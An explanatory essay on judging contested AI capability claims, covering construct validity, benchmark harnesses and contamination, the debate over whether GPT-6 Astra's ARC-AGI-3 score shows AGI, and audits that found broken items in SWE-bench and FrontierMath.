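# Judging contested claims about AI capabilities from benchmark scores and expert opinion

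## What benchmarks measure and why experts are quoted beside them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task in it is called an item. Most of the benchmarks that come up in public argument test large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take in text and produce text. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and governments and customers look at those scores when deciding how far to trust it. People who disagree about what these systems can do, or how dangerous they are, often cite the same scores for opposite conclusions. They also quote prominent researchers, some of whom think the systems are close to human ability and others who think they are far from it.

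Benchmark scores and expert opinions both need interpretation. A score is a count of right answers to particular questions under particular conditions, and it takes further argument to get from that count to a claim about ability. An expert's opinion is one person's judgement, and its weight depends partly on what other experts think and on who chose the expert.

### From a construct to a score

Benchmark makers start with a quality they want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as reasoning. Psychologists call this a construct. The makers then choose a task that should draw on the construct and set a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with GSM8K, OpenAI's collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. They identify its construct as multi-step mathematical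 reasoning. The task is to give short answers to the problems, and the scoring rule is exact match, meaning that the model's final answer must equal the one in the key.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes how the GSM8K benchmark was made. Contractors wrote problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and that a bright middle-school pupil could solve. Other contractors then solved the problems. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a comparison of models across many benchmarks, a problem was included only if the solver's answer matched the writer's. About 7,500 of the problems are for training models and 1,000 are for testing them.

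One item asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people. Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. Exact match checks only the final 6, so a system that added the four and the two because they come first in the problem would also get full marks. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A wrong answer is ambiguous too. The system may have misread the question, chosen the wrong steps or made a multiplication error, and only choosing the wrong steps is plainly a failure of reasoning.

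### Where the idea of construct validity came from

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what people take it to measure. Psychologists dealt with it long before computer scientists did, because intelligence and anxiety, like AI capabilities, cannot be observed directly.

For the first half of the twentieth century, testers mostly treated validity as a single statistic. Shaw and Crisp (2011), in *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, describe how testers compared scores with a criterion, an outside measure they accepted as the true value, and took the correlation as the test's validity. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates". This works well enough for an employer who wants to know which applicants will last in the job, but it doesn't help when the criterion is itself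 doubtful, as every available criterion is for something like intelligence.

After the Second World War, as tests spread through American schools, hospitals and firms, the American Psychological Association set up a committee to decide what test makers should have to show before publishing a test. The term "construct validity" came from that committee, and two of its members gave the idea its standard statement in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). They imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider that it might measure academic ambition instead. The two interpretations lead to different predictions. If the test measures anxiety, scores should agree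 with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and students should also sweat under other threats. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with career aims. Investigators check these predictions and become more confident in one interpretation as the others fail.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to things that people can observe. They conclude that if one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Arguments about whether AI systems can reason have a similar problem. If one party uses "reasoning" to mean getting new problems right and the other means getting them right by steps that a person would accept as valid, both can take the same GSM8K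 score as confirming what they already thought.

Four years later Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, made the checking more systematic. They pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and that part of every score comes from the method. Two questionnaires may agree because both are questionnaires. So they asked testers to measure several traits by several methods, and to show that measures of one trait agree across methods and agree less with measures of other traits. Their classic example of failure was a test of "social intelligence" whose parts agreed with each other no better than with parts of a test of general mental alertness. That evidence gave no reason to think the test measured anything separate from general mental alertness.

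Messick (1995) took the last step in this history, widening the concept in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. He held that validity belongs to how people interpret a score and the actions they base on it, not to the test itself. The question "Is GSM8K valid?" is therefore incomplete until we specify what its scores are taken to mean and how they will be used. Bean and colleagues in effect consider two interpretations. They judge the benchmark generally valid for performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when the interpretation extends to logical reasoning.

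Messick also sorted the ways an interpretation of a score can go wrong. A test may be too narrow, leaving out important parts of the construct, or it may pick up things unrelated to the construct, which can push scores either way. Heavy reading demands in a science exam make it too hard for weak readers who know the science. A comprehension passage that some candidates already know by heart makes it too easy for them. Someone arguing that a model is less capable than its score suggests has reason to look for irrelevant sources of ease, and someone arguing that it is more capable has reason to look for irrelevant sources of difficulty, but a fair reader has to look for both.

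### Six kinds of validity and a driving theory test

Testers now use several narrower terms for the evidence that bears on construct validity. The written theory test that learner drivers take in many countries is a good example, because it is easy to see that passing it is different from being able to drive.

*Face validity* is whether a test appears at first sight to measure the right thing. A driving theory test with questions about road signs and stopping distances has it, but one with questions about the history of the car does not. *Content validity* is whether the items cover all the important parts of the construct, so a theory test with forty questions on parking and none on motorways lacks it. *Convergent validity* is whether scores agree with other tests of the same construct. For example, learners who do well on the theory test should also do well when an instructor quizzes them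 aloud on the rules. *Discriminant validity* is whether scores agree less with tests of different constructs. If theory scores tracked a vocabulary test as closely as they tracked the instructor's quiz, we would suspect that the theory test was largely measuring reading.

*Predictive validity* is whether a score predicts performance outside the test, such as whether people who score high on a driving theory test have fewer accidents in their first year on the road. *Ecological validity* is whether the test resembles the setting people care about. Answering multiple-choice questions on a screen in a quiet room has little in common with driving around a wet roundabout at dusk.

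A driving theory test might cover the rules of the road well and still predict very little about accidents, since accidents also depend on attention, speed and nerve. That counts against the test if someone uses it to claim that a learner will drive safely, but not if they use it to claim only that she knows the rules.

### Harness, contamination and saturation

Testing language models brings complications that testing people does not, or at least not to the same degree. One is the harness, the software around a model during a test, including the prompts, tools, memory and limits on attempts. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to call a calculator, whose result replaced the model's own arithmetic. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* had models do the arithmetic themselves.

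The number of attempts can matter even more. Cobbe and colleagues write test@N for the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in N separate guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem with one guess, its chance of solving it at least once in a hundred guesses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, if the guesses are independent. But this procedure doesn't identify which guesses are right, and a user with a real problem would need to know that. Cobbe and colleagues also had a model write a hundred solutions and a second model, a "verifier", choose which one to submit. A newspaper could report the result of any of these methods as the model's score on GSM8K.

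Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Models train on very large amounts of web text, and GSM8K is on the web with its worked solutions. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower form, in which developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark and, over time, those techniques come to fit that benchmark in particular. Cronbach and Meehl considered the human equivalent, coaching pupils for a test. They held that a score keeps its meaning if coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork, but that the test is a poor measure of ability if only the score improves.

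A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) requires both that the leading models be statistically indistinguishable and that their scores be near the highest level observed on the test, which may be somewhat below 100% if, for example, a few answers in the key are wrong. If the leaders are tied well below that level, the paper calls it "stagnation". Saturation is also different from matching human scores, since two systems can both outscore people and still differ clearly from each other.

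*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that a rising average score could reflect better models, leaked questions or a test that has become too easy, and that the score alone does not show which. It proposes that evaluators publish the response to every item, along with the test conditions, so that outsiders can check for themselves.

### Scores, capability claims and risk claims

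"Maya got 48 out of 50 on her theory paper" is a score. "Maya knows the rules of the road" is a capability claim, and "Maya can drive" is a stronger capability claim based on the same evidence. "It is safe to let Maya drive the school bus" is a risk claim, which depends on her ability, the bus, the route and how bad an accident would be.

Arguments about AI go through the same stages. A model completes a certain share of a set of hacking exercises, with stated tools and a stated number of attempts. Somebody concludes that it can break into real computer systems. Somebody else concludes that releasing it would endanger hospitals, which also depends on who would have access to the model and how good the hospitals' defences are. Developers and regulators sometimes set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous capability at which they say stronger safeguards are due.

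The steps between these claims are easy to miss in ordinary prose. In OpenAI's post announcing GSM8K, Cobbe and his co-authors describe producing correct arguments and recognising incorrect ones as key challenges in developing "more general AI", and call grade-school maths "an ideal testbed" for these capabilities. That may be right, but it claims much more than that a model can solve a word problem about Beth's cookies. Sceptics make the opposite leap when they go from a failed puzzle to "it cannot reason" and then to "it poses no danger". They overlook the difference between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Michael Kane, whose work Shaw and Crisp describe as the current approach to validity in education, would have testers write out every inference and assumption between score and decision, then examine each one.

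### Why disputants turn to experts

Expert testimony is an expert's stated judgement, offered in or out of court as a reason to believe a claim. Once every leading AI system scores near the maximum on a benchmark, the scores cannot show which system is the most capable or whether the newest has improved. This is partly why people arguing about AI ask for the judgement of someone who has worked with the systems.

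Experts are also quoted because the meaning of the scores is in dispute. Bean and colleagues mention disagreements over whether test results show signs of intelligence, and over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear in larger models without having been present in smaller ones. More test items of the same sort would not settle these disagreements if the parties attach different expectations to the word "intelligence". In addition, many of the claims that matter most for policy concern systems that do not exist yet, which benchmarks cannot test. Predicting what models will do in ten years requires extrapolation, and people reasonably want to hear from those who know the field.

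Experts also write test items and judge whether the items cover the subject. Shaw and Crisp note that evidence of content validity traditionally rested on such judgements, and that the experts who made them sometimes had a vested interest in the test. So expert opinion is not necessarily independent evidence in a dispute over scores.

Two faults in the use of expert opinion are roughly like choosing test items badly. The first is selective citation, which means quoting experts or findings because they support a conclusion, without saying where the rest stand. A writer can accurately quote five distinguished researchers who expect disaster, or five who think the idea absurd, without showing how opinion is divided. A survey avoids this by asking a whole population of experts, but it can suffer from the second fault, non-response bias, which arises when people who answer hold different views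 from those who don't. A survey about AI's dangers will overstate how worried the field is if worried researchers are more likely to respond, and understate it if those researchers have tired of questionnaires.

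## Stating the claim and what would count as evidence for it

To weigh a score or an expert's opinion, we first have to know which claim it is supposed to support, and headlines rarely make that clear. In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. They also reported that OpenAI's president thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have arrived. AGI means, very roughly, AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, but published definitions differ widely.

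### Turning a headline into a testable claim

A claim can be tested once it specifies which system has which capability, with which harness, how reliably, and compared with whom. The Astra headline gives only a model's name.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player an unfamiliar game with no instructions. The player has to explore it, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan the moves. The benchmark therefore tests the ability to learn new games by playing them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's tests with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from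 one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

Both figures measure action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a player makes with a human baseline. They are not the percentage of games that Astra finished. Each figure is the best of six runs at different settings of reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, the six scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so the choice of run hardly matters. With the Standard harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and Astra scores below 62.7% at lower settings.

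ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it, so people who never finished don't affect it. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that an average person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in that figure being low, but even if the true average were much higher, a score of 62.7% described as "below human level" would be closer to the average tester's score than a comparison with 100% suggests.

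With these details filled in, the headline might become "With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra completes at least nine in ten levels of new ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the median person who completes them." Someone could test this by writing new games. ARC Prize found that Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels under those conditions, so the claim has good support, but it is not yet a claim about general intelligence.

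### Writing down the steps from score to conclusion

Kane's method of examining each inference between a score and a decision is known as argument-based validation. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt it to machine learning. They write the general form of the argument as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the further assumptions, and I for the conclusion. Their procedure has four steps. The researcher first states the intended conclusion in full, then lists the assumptions that would make it follow, then gathers evidence for and against each assumption, and finally cuts the conclusion back to what the evidence supports. If the new conclusion is very different from the old one, the researcher goes through the steps again.

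Their main example is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The best error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers concluded that computers had become much better at classifying images. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide this inference into three parts. The first, generalisation, goes from the test photographs to new photographs gathered in the same way, and assumes that the test set is large, representative and independent of the models. The second, extrapolation, goes to other image benchmarks, and assumes that models still perform well when the data and the scoring change. The third, conceptualisation, goes from benchmarks to the task of classifying images as people ordinarily understand it, and assumes that the benchmark captures what matters in the task. This last assumption is doubtful because ImageNet gives each photograph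 one correct label, although about a fifth of the photographs could plausibly have several.

The evidence for these assumptions was mixed. When other researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set using the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% lower on it but ranked in the same order. On other image benchmarks, scores also dropped sharply while rankings mostly held. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore drop the claim that ImageNet error rates show how often models go wrong in general, but keep the claim that a model that ranks higher on ImageNet will probably rank higher elsewhere. That is enough to track progress in the field, but someone who wants to know whether a model will misclassify their own photographs needs other evidence.

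The same procedure applies to conclusions from low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used years of survey data to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, and all did badly. The best score for school grades was 0.19, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. Concluding that they are would mean assuming that nobody could have done better with more data or better questions, but the data covered only 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 variables each. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that prediction is likely to be poor with the data normally available. If a set of models failed a benchmark in a similar way, a sceptic could claim no more than a similarly limited conclusion.

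Basing a decision on a conclusion about performance requires further assumptions, including that the decision rule reflects what people stand to gain or lose. Kane compares such an argument to a bridge with several spans, which fails if any one of them fails. It makes sense to test the weakest assumption first, since more support for a strong one will not make up for a weak one.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that two well-supported steps in an argument may not connect. Suppose one study shows that a model answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and another that lawyers catch most errors in memos drafted with a search tool. Both concern "legal work", but they tested different systems on different tasks, so the first result is not a premise for the second. Reynolds also cites vendors who advertised legal research tools as free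 of hallucinations (invented content) because the tools drew on retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Reynolds recommends recording the system, population, conditions, outcome and period at each end of every step, and checking that they match.

### Starting from the capability

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes a different four-step procedure, which starts with the capability rather than the score. The evaluator specifies the claimed capability, identifies the theory of what that capability requires, and works out what the system and its surroundings would need to have if the theory is right. Finally, the evaluator asks whether the benchmark could distinguish a system with the required mechanism from one that gets the same score in another way.

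Kalaitzidis applies this to a proposal for "autonomous learning", in which a system would learn from the real world without people organising its training. On one theory of learning, this requires a live feedback loop between what the system does and how its environment responds. Counting how many trials a system needs to reach a target can't show whether that loop exists, because a system without one might reach the target just as quickly. Counting moves on ARC-AGI-3 has the same limitation. But ARC Prize also examined replays of Astra's games and found that Astra wrote compact notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans. These notes are evidence about how Astra solved the games, which move counts don't measure.

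Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure works well for claims about what a system will do, and often leads to a more modest conclusion. Kalaitzidis's suits claims about the system's internal workings, and often ends in a demand for a different benchmark. It would be too strict for a company that only wants its forms filled in correctly. It also lets people choose a theory of learning that no current system could satisfy. Kalaitzidis treats disagreement over the theory as a useful finding, and accepts that his method should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well. His demonstration covers only one proposal, so the method still has to be compared with ordinary benchmarks on this point.

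### Freiesleben's objection and the reply to it

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that Kane's approach concentrates on whether inferences from a score are justified and offers little help in saying what the score is supposed to measure. He thinks two people using it could go through every step of an argument together, agree on the evidence, and still disagree about whether a model can reason. Freiesleben is a sympathetic critic, since he also co-wrote *The Benchmarking Epistemology*.

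His solution is to define capabilities by nomological networks, as Cronbach and Meehl did for psychological constructs. For reasoning, he suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported account. The theory has narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. A benchmark for reasoning would then be a weighted average of benchmarks for several tasks. The theory also predicts, for example, that across many models, reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and have little to do with scores for emotional intelligence.

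If the predictions fail, either the benchmark or the theory is at fault, and the data alone don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers have less practice than psychologists at designing tests. He acknowledges that the theory describes people and that abilities may be related differently in language models. But he thinks the theory is a sensible place to start, because readers will assume "reasoning" means the same thing for a model as for a person.

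Reynolds replies that the objection doesn't apply to his use of Kane's approach. He uses it to set out and check a series of inferences, without proposing a meaning for "reasoning" or claiming that a model has it. Anyone who does make that claim needs a theory to support it. Even then, showing that a model can reason wouldn't show that a product built on it works well in a law firm. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise allow for theory within the argument-based approach, as an extra condition on conclusions about constructs. Freiesleben himself notes that Kane thought such conclusions typically need a nomological network.

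The objection therefore overstates the disagreement. We can judge "Astra will do well on new games of this kind" from evidence about games, without a theory of intelligence. We need a theory, or at least a definition, to judge "Astra can reason" or "Astra is an AGI."

### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI had arrived

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials.

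Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at a press briefing. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that when people look back and ask when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model." TNW (2026), a technology news site, relayed another remark from the Washington Post, in which Brockman left readers to decide for themselves and added, "I think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang credited Astra with reaching the goal and mentioned the Nvidia hardware on which OpenAI had trained it.

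ARC Prize called the results "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It had also expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI, and it acknowledges that Astra proved it wrong.

The argument from Astra's score to AGI has four steps.

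| Conclusion | Assumption it needs | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra would score about as well on new games of this kind | The test games are representative and played no part in training | OpenAI and ARC Prize both treat the scores this way |
| Astra learns such games as efficiently as people do | The Provider Adapter is a fair condition, and moves are the right measure | OpenAI and ARC Prize, for moves with the Provider Adapter |
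| Astra learns unfamiliar tasks in general as efficiently as people do | Success at closed puzzle games carries over to open-ended tasks | ARC Prize stops before this step |
| Astra is an AGI | AGI means learning of this kind, or follows from it | Brockman and Huang accept the conclusion, though not necessarily by this route |

Much of the public argument was about the harness, which matters at the second step. OpenAI had made its case in July, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages as a game went on, so the model repeatedly had to work the game out again. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. People remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so it seems reasonable to let a model keep its reasoning too. ARC Prize replies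 that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. It now publishes results from the Standard harness, to compare models under identical conditions, alongside results that show what a model can do with its maker's own tools.

I would not call either of Astra's scores, 99.9% or 62.7%, the true one, but a comparison between models has to use the same harness. OpenAI's results table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still an enormous improvement. A good harness may also greatly raise other models' scores. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, report 99.95% with Anthropic's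 Claude Opus 5, which has an official score of about 30%. If that self-reported figure holds up, a near-perfect score is weaker evidence about Astra in particular.

The third step is the weakest. ARC Prize stops there because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. One way to test the step is to check whether Astra's gains over Sol were as large on other benchmarks as on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's own table shows large gains on some kinds of work but almost none on a broad average. Astra scored 41.4% to Sol's 18.1% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step office workflows, and 64.6% to Sol's 22.4% on a benchmark of scientific computing. On a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, however, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7.

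Brockman had other grounds for his claim, so a critic who refutes this argument should answer those too. TNW wrote that OpenAI "declared the AGI era on the strength of a 99.9% score", but Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman saw AI's ability to use a computer as a possible start of the era. Huang's post is harder to answer because it contains so little argument. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Huang's company sells AI chips, which is a reason to want more evidence from him, but his financial interest in the claim doesn't make it false.

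### How the verdict changes with the definition

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Because of the word "any", a single skill that people can learn and Astra can't would refute the claim that Astra is an AGI, whereas success on one family of games supports it only a little. "Efficiently" is ambiguous, because it could refer to moves or money. Astra used about half as many moves as the human baseline, so it is more efficient than people by that measure. It is almost certainly less efficient in money. Its run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, $17,332 would pay for more than 1,350 games, and the public set has 25. On this definition, the evidence falls well short of showing that Astra is an AGI.

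OpenAI's Charter, as Business Standard quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC-AGI-3 has little bearing on this because its tasks are puzzle games, which few people do as paid work. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, are more relevant. But these scores don't show whether Astra outperforms humans unless we also know how people do on the same tasks. Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower than Sol on an Artificial Analysis benchmark that covers tasks from 44 occupations. Settling the matter would require comparing Astra, working unsupervised, with competent workers across a representative range of jobs. Until then, the claim that Astra meets the Charter's definition is unproven.

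A system could meet one of these definitions and fail the other. A machine that learned every skill as quickly as a person, but hadn't yet been taught a trade, would meet only ARC Prize's definition. A machine that was slow to learn anything new could meet only the Charter's, if a company had trained it at vast expense on every common job.

Huang has used a much easier standard. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says AGI has been now been 'achieved'* describes an earlier interview in which he said that AGI already existed, depending on the definition, and suggested that an AI might temporarily run a billion-dollar company by creating a popular service. TechSpot (2026) counts the September post as his second such announcement of the year. If AGI had arrived by the first, Astra can't be the model that achieved it, and its ARC-AGI-3 score is irrelevant to whether AGI has arrived.

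Some definitions are too loose for any result to count against them. TNW attributes to OpenAI the view that AGI means systems "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans or what they are doing. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days before the launch.

Sceptics can change definitions as well. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, complains that Marcus helped develop one definition of AGI and then argued from ten requirements set out in a bet. It thinks several of those requirements describe something closer to superintelligence. The same complaint is hard to make about ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra an AGI, because before any model came near a perfect score, the foundation had said what such a score would not prove.

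## Checking the items, the scoring and the size of the error

The argument from Astra's score to AGI relied on the unexamined assumption that the benchmark had marked the answers correctly. Audits published in 2026 found faulty items in large parts of three well-known benchmarks, two in coding and one in mathematics. Before interpreting a score, it is worth checking how the makers defined what they were measuring and chose the items, whether the answer key and scoring rule are right, whether the models had seen the items before, and how much the score could have differed by chance.

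### A review of 445 benchmark papers

Bean and colleagues give the broadest picture of how benchmark makers handle these matters. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", and found 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445.

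Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. The contested definitions come from about 37% of all the papers, although Bean and colleagues later give the 47.8% as a share of benchmarks. A benchmark with a contested definition can still be useful if its makers state which meaning they chose and readers keep to it.

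The items in a benchmark are a sample of all the items that could have tested the same construct. In 12.3% of cases, the makers used whatever datasets were at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME questions would not predict how well it performs with larger numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling.

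About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark had construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

These percentages depend partly on who coded the papers. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what random answers would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. On a question with four possible answers, random coding would produce 25% agreement, so 0.524 corresponds to the same answer about 64% of the time. Other reviewers might well have counted more or fewer contested definitions, though they would probably have agreed more closely on whether a paper reported a statistical test.

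A review of papers also can't show whether the scores are right, because that requires going through the items. Bean and colleagues studied what makers wrote about their benchmarks and did not re-mark any answers. A benchmark may have a wrong answer key even if its paper gives a careful definition and discusses validity at length, and scores reported without error bars may still be accurate to within a point. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted.

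### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. Its 500 items come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. The model receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. A program then runs tests that the model has not seen, some to check that the bug is gone and some to check that nothing else has broken. The model gets the point only if its change passes all of them. Developers wrote many of these tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can fail a different fix that works equally well.

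OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older version, and the company kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's review of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

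In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for extra functionality. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven had various other faults.

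OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4%. That rate isn't a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble with, and a faulty test is one reason a model has trouble. The 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems.

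Choosing problems that o3 often failed was also a poor way to find tests that are too easy to pass. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines this kind of error. METR recruited four maintainers (developers who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed changes that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them.

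OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. A day later *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks, analysed with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the function in question. One task is to let users register without an email address, but its tests always supply one. Another task's tests contain the original bug. They require the statement "3 is not one of the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be evaluated as false, although it is true, so a correct solution fails.

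OpenAI later reported its own audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Human engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

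OpenAI has an interest in these findings because it sells coding models, which look better whenever a faulty test explains one of their failures. However, it first criticised a benchmark it had made and then one it had recommended, and it also reported problems with its own GPT-5.2. It identified example tasks that outsiders can look up in public code. The LessWrong audit had already reached a similar verdict on SWE-bench Pro, so self-interest alone does not explain OpenAI's. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, once described the error rate in SWE-bench Verified as relatively low, but its page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

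Lenient scoring is a particular risk when AI agents carry out long tasks, because there is often no single right answer. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark. Running such an agent is an easy way to check a scoring rule. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 did not report a chance-corrected measure of agreement between markers. He picked the papers to illustrate the main problems, so the proportion may differ across the field.

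### Epoch's correction of FrontierMath

Epoch has had to correct one of its own benchmarks, FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. The hardest problems are in Tier 4. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure for problems with errors was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In the version released on 12 June, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven.

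Epoch gained little from announcing that so much of its work was wrong, which is a reason to believe the announcement. But Epoch isn't disinterested. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, while Epoch uses the benchmark to compare OpenAI's models with those of OpenAI's rivals. Epoch discloses this arrangement on the benchmark's page.

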